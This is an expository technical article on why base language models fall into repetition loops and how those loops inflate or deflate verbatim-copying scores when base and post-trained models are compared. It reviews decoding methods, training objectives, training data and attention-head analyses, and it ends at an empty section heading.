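# Looping in base language models and how it distorts comparisons of verbatim copying

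## What is compared, and how a loop changes the score

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. To write, it picks one continuation, adds it to the text and computes again. Models that write this way sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence until they reach the length limit. They also copy from text they are given. For example, if a model is given an article and asked for an essay on the same subject, the essay may contain some of the article's sentences word for word.

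Looping and copying are easy to confuse when a program counts matching words. This matters most when a researcher compares versions of a model from before and after it learned to follow instructions, to find out which copies more. If one version loops more often, the counts may differ because of the looping rather than because one version copies more of the article.

### Two versions of one model

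The earlier version is the base model, which is trained only to predict the next token of its training text. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Post-training is any further training on instructions, preferences or rewards, and it produces a post-trained model, such as a chat model. Post-training methods vary. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) used publicly released pairs of base and instruction-following models. The instruction-following models had undergone supervised tuning on instructions, and some were then further optimized towards preferred answers.

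Both versions receive the same source text in the prompt and write at length from it. The researcher then computes a copying score for each output, often the share of it that lies inside n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that also appear in the source. The score depends on n because two unrelated English texts will share many two-word runs but very few ten-word ones. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines "copy share" as the fraction of an answer's words inside verbatim matches of at least five words. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) uses an older measure for news summaries that has no minimum length. Its "coverage" is the percentage of a summary's words that belong to any fragment shared with the article, even a single word, so a ten-word summary with seven borrowed words scores 0.7.

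What the two models write also depends on how the software picks each token. The model supplies only a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns logits into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, t, adjusts how sharply it does so:

p(i) = exp(u_i / t) / Σ_j exp(u_j / t)

Here u_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If a vocabulary has two tokens with logits 2 and 1, the more likely token has a probability of 73% at t = 1, 88% at t = 0.5, and more than 99.99% at t = 0.1. As t approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so gives the same output every time for the same prompt.

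Top-p sampling keeps some randomness but excludes the least likely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as "nucleus sampling". At each step, it finds the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from that set. With p = 0.9 and four candidates at 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, it keeps the first three and drops the last. If one token has a probability of 95%, with the same p, the set contains only that token, and top-p sampling makes the same choice as greedy decoding.

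### Where a match can come from

When a program finds that a sentence in the output matches other text, the model may have reused the sentence from the source, which is called verbatim reuse if the wording is identical. The model may instead have repeated something it wrote a moment earlier. A span that repeats back to back, often until the length limit, is called a loop. Or the model may be reciting, which means reproducing a passage from its training data that was not in the prompt.

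These origins can overlap. If the source text is a page from a famous novel, a matching sentence in the output could come from the prompt or from memory, and the string looks the same either way.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained three commercial-scale models to expand plot summaries into prose. The models then recited up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not used in that extra training. The researchers wanted to measure only recitation, which is the reverse of the problem here. Because the plot summaries in their prompts often contained exact phrases from the books, they excluded matching words that also appeared in the prompt. The base version of one model, Llama-3.1-405B, recited a great deal, while the instruction-tuned version recited almost nothing until further training on Haruki Murakami's novels restored most of the recitation.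 A base model may therefore match a well-known source more often just because it recites more.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) plots repetition separately from reuse in summaries by versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One chart shows the n-grams that were absent from the source, and another shows the n-grams that occurred more than once within a summary. Most copying scores include only the first of these measures.

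A case in Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, shows what a single figure can hide. The task was to find the three most frequent made-up words in a very long list. One model spent its entire budget of 16,384 tokens on its reasoning and never answered, and 97.6% of that reasoning overlapped with the prompt. The printed excerpt begins as a transcription of the list and later circles among a handful of the words. The percentage does not separate the transcribing from the circling. (Fang and colleagues call this a base model, but they mean the starting point of their experiment; it had already learned to reason step by step before answering.)

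### Inability or habit

Researchers compare copying before and after post-training to learn whether a model stays close to its source's wording because it can't rephrase the material or because its training taught it to. Both versions share the same pretraining, so copying that appears only after post-training looks like a learned habit, while copying that the base model already does at the same rate must have an earlier origin. This inference can fail, because post-training may also make the model better at paraphrasing, which could offset an increase in learned copying. Only reuse of the source helps answer the question, since loops are mostly evidence about decoding and recitation is evidence about memory.

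There is good evidence that training can teach a model to copy. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever earns a high reward, using rewards derived from 60,000 human comparisons of summaries. The resulting models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, although nobody had asked for copying. Ziegler and colleagues explain that the labellers were told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. The untuned model already copied occasionally, and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced the copying. They add that some labellers may have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. When they trained the same GPT-2 on human-written summaries before applying reinforcement learning, the rates were 6% for Reddit posts and 30% for news articles.

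Pham and colleagues found something similar in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. They rewarded it for the share of its sentences that a checking program judged to be supported by the supplied passages. Its copy share rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. Their remedy, which gives credit only to supported sentences that the model did not copy, lowered the same model's average copy share over five test sets from 28.1% to 22.2%. So post-training can increase or decrease copying. However, their "base model" was already instruction-tuned, so this compares two post-trained models. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes training that deliberately makes a model copy more from its context to reduce invented facts.

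Copying scores also depend on ability, because a model can fail at exact copying. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce a span of the prompt exactly when instructed to, and a decoding method that makes such copying more reliable. A low copying score may mean that a model wrote its own sentences or that it tried to quote and got a word wrong.

A researcher cannot predict from any of this whether the base model or its post-trained version should copy more from a given source, so a distorted result would not stand out.

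### Four hundred tokens

The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any score that divides matching tokens by all tokens. Each model writes 400 tokens from the same source text. The post-trained model copies 80 of them, so its score is 20%.

The base model writes 100 tokens, 25 of which are a sentence from the source. Then it repeats one 25-token sentence 12 times, which fills the remaining 300 tokens. Its score depends on which sentence it repeats.

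| Output | Tokens matching the source | All tokens | Score | Gap to the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model | 80 | 400 | 20% | |
| Base model, looping on the copied sentence | 325 | 400 | 81% | +61 points |
| Base model, looping on a sentence of its own | 25 | 400 | 6% | −14 points |
| Base model with the repeats removed | 25 | 100 | 25% | +5 points |

In the 100 tokens it wrote before it started looping, the base model reused the source slightly more than the post-trained model did. A researcher who scores the full outputs will report that the base model copies either four times as much as the post-trained model or less than a third as much, even though those 100 tokens are the same in both cases.

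The score is a weighted average. Let r be the copying rate outside the loop and λ the share of the output that the loop fills; let m be 1 if the looped span matches the source and 0 if it doesn't. Then

score = (1 − λ) · r + λ · m

With r = 0.25 and λ = 0.75, this gives 81% if the loop repeats copied text and 6% if it repeats the model's own text. Even a little looping can reverse the comparison. Once loops on the model's own text fill more than a fifth of the output, a true rate of 25% falls below the post-trained model's 20%. In a 400-token output, four extra copies of a 25-token sentence are enough to cause this.

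Real studies average over many outputs, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose one base output in ten loops as in the table and the other nine copy at 25%. If the loops are all on copied sentences, the mean is 30.6%, and the gap to the post-trained model grows from 5 points to nearly 11. If they are all on the model's own sentences, the mean is 23.1% and the gap shrinks to 3 points; it changes sign when a little over a quarter of the outputs loop this way. A real collection would probably contain both kinds of loop, so the errors would partly cancel, but by an amount that can't be calculated from the mean.

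A loop of this size is not unusual. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) counts an output as containing a loop if a span of at least four tokens occurs at least five times in a row and the repeats together cover at least 60 tokens. The base model's loop in the example is several times larger than this criterion requires.

Nobody appears to have measured the distortion directly on long pieces written from a supplied source, but the usual formulas, as written, don't guard against it. Grusky and colleagues count the words of a summary that belong to a shared fragment, and Pham and colleagues count the words inside long matches. Under either definition, a copied sentence that occurs thirteen times is counted thirteen times. Fang and colleagues slide a window of n tokens along the output and record how often its contents occur anywhere in the prompt. This also counts every repeat, except for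 the few windows that span the end of one copy and the start of the next.

### When the error fails to cancel

If both versions looped equally often and on the same kinds of sentence, their scores would both be wrong, but the comparison might still be valid. Otherwise, looping can act as a confound, which is something that differs between the two groups along with the thing under study and independently affects the result. Earlier research on copying has also faced confounds. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) reports that summarization systems whose output had higher coverage also tended to score higher on automatic tests of faithfulness to the article. A better faithfulness score could therefore come from a more careful system or from one that only copied more text. Fang and colleagues found that models which copied more of the prompt into their reasoning got more answers wrong. Hard problems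 might have caused both the copying and the errors, so the researchers grouped the problems by the number of reasoning steps required and found the same pattern within the groups.

There is some indirect evidence that base models get stuck in loops more easily than post-trained ones. Ren and Wang gave models a series of sentences, each with a gap that many words could fill. The same target word recurred in four of them, with unrelated sentences in between. By the fourth occurrence, the log-probability of the target had risen by 2.11 to 4.12 in the seven base models and by 0.61 to 1.85 in the eight instruction-tuned ones. If those are natural logarithms, the word had become roughly 8 to 60 times as probable for the base models and 2 to 6 times as probable for the instruction-tuned ones. The evidence is indirect because the experiment tested single words at a distance and didn't let the models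 keep generating until they looped. But a repeated phrase tends to become more probable with every repeat, so one would expect a model that gets stuck more easily to show a larger boost from each earlier occurrence.

Either model in a comparison can loop, not only the base model. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found loops at temperature 0 in every reasoning model tested, and some looped heavily while their ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts barely looped. The pair of models being compared therefore determines which score is distorted more.

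A researcher who notices the loops may try to prevent them, usually with a repetition penalty, a decoding rule that lowers the scores of tokens already in the context. This can distort the comparison in a second way. Because the source text is also in the context, a penalty strong enough to break a loop may steer the model away from the source's wording from the first word it writes. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports a small example of this kind of damage. With the penalty at 1.30, the stock refusal "I cannot help with that" came out as "I cannot help with thus", because the standard words had already occurred. In our example, a penalty might stop the loop and let the base model fill all 400 tokens with non-repeating text, only 40 tokens of it from the source. Its score would then be 10%, half that of the post-trained model, and the output would contain no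 loop to indicate a problem.

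## How repetition builds up in GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a sample news article about a herd of unicorns that the model had generated by picking each token partly at random. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the same opening but searched for a highly probable continuation. The model began a sentence about a scientific study and then wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over.

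This is puzzling because training raises the probability a model gives to human-written text, so one would expect the most probable text to read like good human writing. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers offered three main explanations for the loops: the decoding method, the training objective and the training data. If loops came only from the decoding method, researchers could compare copying fairly by decoding a base model and its post-trained version in the same way. But if loops also depend on training, one model may still loop more than the other under identical settings.

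### The most probable text is repetitive

Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the openings of web pages, up to 40 tokens each, and had it generate up to 200 more tokens. They compared several decoding methods on 5,000 passages, including greedy decoding, top-p sampling, beam search (which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones) and top-k sampling (which draws from the k most probable tokens). They counted a passage as looping if it ended in a phrase of at least two tokens that occurred at least three times in a row. This criterion is much looser than the 60-token one in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*.

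| Decoding method | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 is equivalent to choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at every step.

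Changing only how the software picked tokens moved one model's rate of looping from about one passage in 450 to nearly three in four. Lowering the temperature to 0.7, which still left some randomness, raised the rate to almost 9%.

The figure for beam search makes it seem less prone to looping than it is. Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams produce fewer loops largely because they produce shorter texts. With a beam of 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 stopped writing immediately after the prompt. A low loop count can therefore just mean that the texts were short. This could also distort a comparison where one model writes shorter answers than the other.

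The perplexities show that greedy decoding and beam search find text the model rates as far more probable than human text. Looping text is therefore text the model rates highly, rather than the result of a failed search. This is the main argument against maximizing probability, and Holtzman and colleagues concluded that maximization is the wrong goal for open-ended writing. They conjectured that human writing is unpredictable by its nature, because people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained to predict one word at a time would be unlikely to solve the problem. *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) later found that, in 1,000 Wikipedia texts, the human writer's next token was the one GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, rated most probable only 37% of the time.

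Holtzman and colleagues limited their conclusion to open-ended writing. In translation and summarization, the input restricts the output, and repetition is less of a problem. Writing an essay from a supplied article presumably falls between these cases, so GPT-2's loop rates on web pages don't necessarily apply to it.

Sampling can produce nonsense because the thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely add up to a substantial probability. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why discarding these tokens helps. Methods that discard tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token they draw has a nonzero probability in real language. This explains the gain in coherence but not the loops, which consist of the most likely tokens.

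### A different training objective

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that the model's probabilities are themselves wrong and that a new decoding method doesn't change them. Most of their experiments used their own model, trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They gave it 50 words of an article and had it write 100 more by greedy decoding. On average, 43% of the four-word sequences in its continuations repeated earlier ones, compared with 0.5% in human text.

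The measure is one minus the ratio of distinct runs to all runs. A 100-word text has 97 overlapping four-word runs, so 43% means that about 42 of them are duplicates. Unlike Holtzman and colleagues' count, this measure includes repeats scattered through the text and gives a share of the text rather than of passages. The two figures for greedy decoding, 43% and 74%, are therefore not comparable. In this experiment, beam search repeated more than greedy decoding (52% against 44% on a second set of articles). All continuations had the same length, which supports the view that beam search looked better on GPT-2 because it stopped early.

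Standard next-token training maximizes the likelihood of human text. Welleck and colleagues saw two flaws in this objective. It adjusts the whole distribution and puts little emphasis on which token ranks first, even though greedy decoding always picks that token. It also trains the model to predict only the next token, always after human text, so the model never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

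Welleck and colleagues also measured repetition without having the model generate text. Given real Wikipedia text, the model's top prediction was a word from the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, whereas the real next word was such a repeat only 49% of the time. A perfectly accurate model could show the same gap, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the probabilities are wrong. Suppose that "the" has a 20% chance of coming next and each of a hundred rarer words has less than 1%. The top prediction is then always "the", which has almost certainly occurred already, though the next word is usually something else. When Welleck and colleagues drew from the 50 most likely words instead of taking the first, the share of repeats fell to 51%, close to the figure for real text.

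Their stronger evidence comes from changing the objective. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for giving probability to unwanted tokens:

penalty = −Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over the unwanted tokens c. The penalty for each one is near zero when its probability is near zero, and grows without limit as its probability approaches one. In the first version, the unwanted tokens are all the earlier tokens in the passage except the correct next token. In the second, the model generates continuations during training, and the penalty applies to tokens in a repeated run. Using both versions together reduced repetition under greedy decoding from 44.2% to 5.8%.

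The second version also reduced repetition in the medium-sized GPT-2, from 50.6% to 4.2%. As a control, Welleck and colleagues trained the model further on the same articles with the ordinary objective, which lowered repetition only to 46.0%, so most of the drop came from the new penalty rather than the extra training.

Still, the penalty could remove loops without reversing their cause, by suppressing a tendency that arises elsewhere.

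GPT-2's repetitions could also be inexact. In one of Welleck and colleagues' examples, the prompt describes the first pair of a crustacean's legs as "armed with a large" and breaks off in the middle of the next word. GPT-2 completed this with a laser cannon, then described the second, third and fourth pairs in the same words, changing only the number. A program that looks for identical spans back to back would miss this, but each round repeats wording from the prompt, and a copying score with a short minimum length would count it every time.

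### Reading the probability of a repeat

Holtzman and colleagues had already found that a repeated phrase becomes more probable with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, long or short, and even for random ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. Their model had 750 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Large, and followed Welleck and colleagues in its design and its training on Wikitext-103.

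Xu and colleagues used teacher forcing, in which they fed the model a fixed text and recorded the probability it gave each token, without having it generate any text. They illustrated this with the sentence "I love oranges." They first measured the probability of "oranges" after "I love", then after "I love oranges. I love". By adding more copies, they could plot the probability of each word against the number of times the sentence had already occurred.

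Xu and colleagues did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, each repeated 100 times. For each repeat they computed three averages: the probability of the sentence's tokens, the share of tokens that were more probable than at their first occurrence, and the share that were both more probable and ranked first. They call the last one the "winner rate". It is relevant to greedy decoding because greedy decoding always selects the token that ranks first.

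Xu and colleagues found that a single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in all three collections. The probabilities kept rising with further repeats until they reached a ceiling, an effect known as self-reinforcement. They also found that the probability of a sentence rose faster and higher if it was initially more probable. To check this, they sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, and the groups that started higher also ended higher.

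Together these findings describe how a loop starts. Greedy decoding produces sentences made of highly probable tokens, which have the strongest self-reinforcement. Once such a sentence is in the context, its words are more likely to be the most probable tokens again. If the model repeats the sentence, another repeat becomes even more likely. Xu and colleagues saw the same rise when their model looped on its own, repeating that a lunar crater lies "on the southern edge of the northern highlands". The probability of a word in that sentence rose as the model kept repeating it.

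The average token probability can level off well below 1. In the plots of Xu and colleagues, its axis ends at about 0.6, even for 100 repeats. Greedy decoding can loop at that level, since a token with a probability of 60% always ranks first. But if the tokens of a 20-token sentence have an average probability of 0.6, the chance that sampling from all tokens reproduces the sentence once more is at most 0.6 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 27,000. At an average of 0.99, the chance can be as high as 82%. Some sentences reach extremely high probabilities after a few repeats, and sampling might not break those loops for a long time.

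Human writers almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.02% of the sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the one before. They suggest that the model has learned a shortcut: when the last few words match an earlier passage, it copies the word that came next there. They didn't look for the cause inside the network, but later studies looked for it in individual attention heads and neurons.

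The shortcut applies to copying as well as looping. A sentence in a supplied article is also an earlier occurrence in the context, and once the model has written the sentence's first few words, the rest should become more probable. Xu and colleagues placed the earlier copy directly before the test sentence, so their experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is when the copy is several pages back. If the effect persists at that distance, verbatim reuse of a source and the first repeat of a loop have the same cause, and a change in training that affects one may well affect the other.

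Their remedy, which they named DITTO, trains the model on artificial loops. It takes a sentence from the training text, repeats it until the input is full, and applies this penalty to each token of each repeat:

penalty = −log(1 − |p_n − λ · p_(n−1)|)

Here p_n is the token's probability in the nth repeat, and λ is at most 1. The penalty is zero when each probability is λ times the previous one. With λ = 0.5, the setting used for the Wikipedia model, a token's probability should fall from 0.4 to 0.2 in the next repeat and to 0.1 in the one after.

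Under greedy decoding, DITTO reduced repeated four-word runs from 44.2% to 22.0% and duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%. Perplexity on human text improved slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3, and human judges preferred the new model's text to the original model's in 84% of comparisons. For a model that summarizes news articles, a much milder penalty (λ = 0.9) worked better. Xu and colleagues conjecture that loops are less of a problem when the task gives the model less freedom.

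Xu and colleagues also tried a variant that penalized a repeat only when its probability was too high. The resulting model gave almost no probability to a sentence that had already occurred once, and its text was less like human writing. They wanted their models to stay able to repeat names and set phrases, as documents must, but they didn't test whether the models still quoted from a source. A model that had learned to avoid every second occurrence would presumably quote less, which would lower its copying score even if it paraphrased no better.

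### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, proposed that the earlier explanations share an underlying cause: models learn to repeat from the many repeated phrases in human text. They divided each of five text collections, including Wikipedia, court opinions and medical papers, into six parts of equal length, from least to most repetitive, and trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on each part. Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

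A correlation like this is weak evidence because the most repetitive articles probably also differ from the others in subject and form. The second experiment avoids this problem by using all the data. During training, Li and colleagues hid each repeated two-word phrase with a probability of 60% from the model's attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier words to predict the next one. On Wikitext-103, this cut the share of repeated two-word runs under greedy decoding from 47.1% to 9.8%. Hiding the same number of random words cut it only to 38.3%.

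All of these models were still trained with the ordinary likelihood objective, so that objective doesn't inevitably produce heavy repetition. This counts against Welleck and colleagues' explanation. But perplexity on human text rose from 22.0 to 28.3, so the repeats had evidently been helping the model predict that text. When Li and colleagues masked earlier mentions of words tied to a text's subject, an ordinary GPT-2 gave the next mention a noticeably lower probability. Masking made no difference for grammatical words. Copying from context is thus partly a useful skill, learned because it improves prediction.

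Li and colleagues' claim that repetition is the fundamental factor is harder to accept in full. They re-tested a method that favours words that haven't yet occurred in the passage. It lowered repetition from 47.1% to 12.5% when applied to the whole text, and to 17.5% when applied only to repeated words, which make up 19% of the text. They take the second result as evidence that the repeated words are what matters. But applying the method to an equally large random selection of words lowered repetition to 23.0%, which achieved about 70% of the full reduction. In their tests, DITTO lowered the share of repeated four-word runs only from 32.6% to 28.3%, whereas Xu and colleagues, who invented it, had halved that share. Li and colleagues used a smaller model and shorter training passages, which may account for some of the difference.

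They then looked at larger models in the OPT family. Repetition dropped sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, but further increases in size helped less, and the 66-billion-parameter version still repeated itself a great deal. Their experiment on instruction tuning bears directly on comparisons of base and post-trained models. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2 on three sets of instructions and responses: the widely used Alpaca set, one they made from Wikipedia sentences, and a mixture of the two. All the models continued Wikipedia text by greedy decoding.

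| Version of Llama 2 | Repeated two-word runs in the tuning data | Repeated two-word runs in the output |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia | 10.3% | 54.1% |

With identical decoding, the base model repeated itself three times as much as the version tuned on Alpaca. Tuning on Wikipedia sentences in the form of instructions slightly increased repetition by this measure, so the instruction format alone doesn't reduce it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the low repetition in Alpaca, but Alpaca also differs from Wikipedia in subject and style, and they didn't separate these influences. Researchers can't assume that a tuned model loops less without knowing what it was tuned on.

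### What the model contributes and what decoding selects

The three explanations conflict less than they seem to. Welleck and colleagues' results show this, because they varied both their model's decoding and its training. Under greedy decoding, 44.2% of the model's four-word runs were repeats. Switching to top-p sampling with p = 0.9 reduced this to 1.5% without retraining, and unlikelihood training reduced it to 5.8% without changing the decoding. Heavy looping in this model thus required both probabilities that favour repeats and a decoding method that picks the most probable token.

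Only some of the experiments separate the model's effect from that of the decoding method. Under teacher forcing the text is fixed and nothing is decoded, so the rise in a repeated sentence's probability is a property of the model. The repetition rates from generated text (74%, 43% and the figures for Llama 2) reflect the model and greedy decoding together. The winner rate is an intermediate case, because it is computed on fixed text but records only which token ranks first.

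A model can also show self-reinforcement but rarely loop, if something keeps it from making the first few repeats. Xu and colleagues repeated their teacher-forcing test on models after unlikelihood training and found that probabilities still rose with almost every repeat. Yet the combined version of that training left fewer repeated runs under greedy decoding than DITTO did (7.6% against 22.0%), although DITTO had reversed the rise.

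The rise also doesn't prove that the model is wrong about language. The 0.02% figure is how often any sentence is followed by a copy of itself, but once the model has read the same sentence five times, the relevant rate is how often a sixth copy follows five. In songs, tables and damaged web pages, it may usually follow. None of these papers measured that rate, so the teacher-forcing curves don't show whether the model overestimates repetition or has correctly learned a pattern in rare texts. Greedy decoding is a problem either way, because it can lead the model into such a text by itself.

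Greedy decoding also exaggerates small differences between models. If only two words are possible and the one that continues a loop has a probability of 51% in one model and 49% in another, greedy decoding picks it every time in the first model and never in the second. Something similar happened on a larger scale in Welleck and colleagues' models, where perplexity was almost the same before and after unlikelihood training (25.6 and 26.7) but repetition differed by a factor of more than seven. A large gap in looping between a base model and its chat version may therefore come from a modest difference in their probabilities.

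Zhu and colleagues give an example of a model looping on text from its prompt. They gave GPT-3, a much larger base model than GPT-2, a short text that began "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii." Under greedy decoding, GPT-3 added his date of birth, repeated the prompt's sentence with the date attached, and was starting to repeat it again where the excerpt ends.

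## Pythia: spontaneous loops and copying from the prompt

GPT-3 looped on a sentence from its prompt, whereas GPT-2 looped on the name of a university that it had generated itself. The two kinds of loop look the same once they are running. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether they have the same cause. They used Pythia, a family of base models that the research group EleutherAI released in many sizes, and most of their results come from the 1.4-billion-parameter version.

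If looping and copying from a source text were a single tendency, researchers could estimate one from the other. For example, a base model that looped more than its chat version would presumably also copy more sentences from a supplied article.

### One loop, two prompts

Mahaut and Franzon took 16,000 well-formed human sentences from the Pile, Pythia's training data. They cut each sentence to its first 50 characters and had Pythia continue it by greedy decoding. In 82% of cases the continuation fell into a loop, which they defined as a span of more than one token that repeats at least twice. The looped spans averaged about 25 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence.

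The smallest model tested, with 70 million parameters, looped after 99% of the openings. The largest, with 6.9 billion, looped after 83%, which was not visibly different from the rate for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, about a fifth its size.

They then built two prompts for each loop. The first contained the human opening and whatever the model had written before the loop began. The second contained only the looped span, twice in a row. In one example, the span was "The ruthenium complexes are more efficient catalysts than the iridium complexes." Every second prompt also produced a loop. The loop is spontaneous after the first prompt and induced after the second, but the model writes the same tokens in both cases, so any difference in its internal computation must come from the prompt.

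Mahaut and Franzon averaged the token probabilities in each cycle (one complete pass through the span). The average was high from the start in spontaneous loops, but in induced loops it was much lower at first, rose steeply around the second cycle and then approached the same high level.

Part of this contrast comes from the prompt design. A spontaneous loop begins with tokens that greedy decoding has just selected, so each already ranked first. The low starting point for induced loops comes from a baseline prompt that contains only one copy of the span, without the text that originally preceded it.

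### Which attention heads favour the loop

Each layer of a model like Pythia contains several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the computation for the current position. To find out which heads promote a loop, Mahaut and Franzon trained a mapping for each head that converts its output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then compared the score of the token that would continue the loop with the score of the most likely token that would break it. A head's "contrast" is the first score minus the second, so it is positive if the head promotes continuing the loop and negative if it promotes breaking it.

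| Attention head | Spontaneous loop | Induced loop |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | jumps at the second cycle, then fades | up to about 0.15, and stays active |
| Layer 9, head 9 | jumps at the second cycle, then fades slowly | fades faster, to below zero |
| Layer 8, head 12 | about 0.15 | negative |
| Layer 10, head 2 | never above 0.05 | about 0.15 |
| Other heads | most slightly positive, none clearly negative | most near zero, a few as low as −0.18 |

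The first two heads take part in both kinds of loop. In spontaneous loops they peak only at the second cycle, when the context already contains two copies of the span. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a spontaneous loop starts differently, with many heads each contributing a little, and that its first repeats then trigger the same copying as in an induced loop.

Mahaut and Franzon trained each mapping to match the model's final prediction, so the contrast shows what one can predict from a head's output, but not whether the loop would stop without that head. The division into two mechanisms depends on the model. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the same two heads dominated both conditions. The 6.9-billion-parameter version looked more like the main model, but Mahaut and Franzon ran it at reduced numerical precision, which makes its results less reliable.

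### How the loops respond to sampling

Mahaut and Franzon next replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling. They recorded how many outputs still contained a repeated span and how closely that span matched the one from greedy decoding. They measured the match with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

With p below 0.5 and only a few cycles in the prompt, nearly all outputs still contained repetition in both conditions. But the wording changed. The match with the greedy loop fell below 0.5 for induced loops and below 0.25 for spontaneous ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. When they put more cycles into the prompt, the induced loops kept almost exactly the greedy wording even at high p, while the spontaneous ones continued to vary. (One sentence in their discussion says that sampling tends to change the repeated tokens in induced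 loops, but their measurements show this only for prompts with few cycles.)

In one example, with greedy decoding, the model endlessly repeated a link for downloading a film after both prompts. The loop-inducing prompt produced the same loop at p = 0.2, 0.6 and 1. After the other prompt, the model looped on a different film's link at p = 0.2 and wrote about a film with a strong female lead at p = 0.6.

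These rates are far higher than the 0.36% that Holtzman and colleagues found for GPT-2 with p = 0.95. But Mahaut and Franzon used only prompts that had already led to loops and counted an output as repetitive after a single repeat.

A copying score depends on which sentence a loop repeats, so changing p could alter a base model's score without changing its loop rate. Mahaut and Franzon didn't compute copying scores, so how often this happens is unknown.

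### Induction heads

Researchers had linked repetition to a particular type of attention head before Mahaut and Franzon's study. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, explain how this takes two steps. Suppose that "ruthenium complexes" has appeared once and the model has just written "ruthenium" again:

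1. A head in an earlier layer has passed information about each token to the next position. The position of "complexes" therefore carries a trace of "ruthenium".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, matches the current "ruthenium" with that trace. It attends to "complexes" and raises its score.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, says this pair of heads is sufficient for the behaviour in a small two-layer model. The mechanism is more complex in larger models.

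These two steps would produce the copying shortcut that Xu and colleagues proposed, so the same heads could support both verbatim reuse and loops. Their activity depends strongly on the text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured how far each head departed from its average behaviour. On natural text, the induction heads ranked in the bottom third of the network's heads on this measure. On repeated text, four of them showed the largest increases of any heads.

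Researchers test what the heads do by removing them and observing the change, which is called ablation. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) did this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. In their main task, the model saw ten labelled examples and had to tell patterned sequences such as "XHXH" from random ones such as "ZEWF". They removed the 31 of 1,024 heads (3%) that scored highest on a test for induction. The share of patterned sequences that the model labelled correctly fell by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the type of pattern.

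They also took 100 texts in which the model had looped under greedy decoding and removed the heads at the point where the repetition began. Removing the top 3% sharply reduced the number of looping texts. But removing randomly chosen heads also reduced the number somewhat, and removing more than the top 3% brought some loops back. So induction heads contribute to loops, but other heads evidently do too.

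### Repetition neurons

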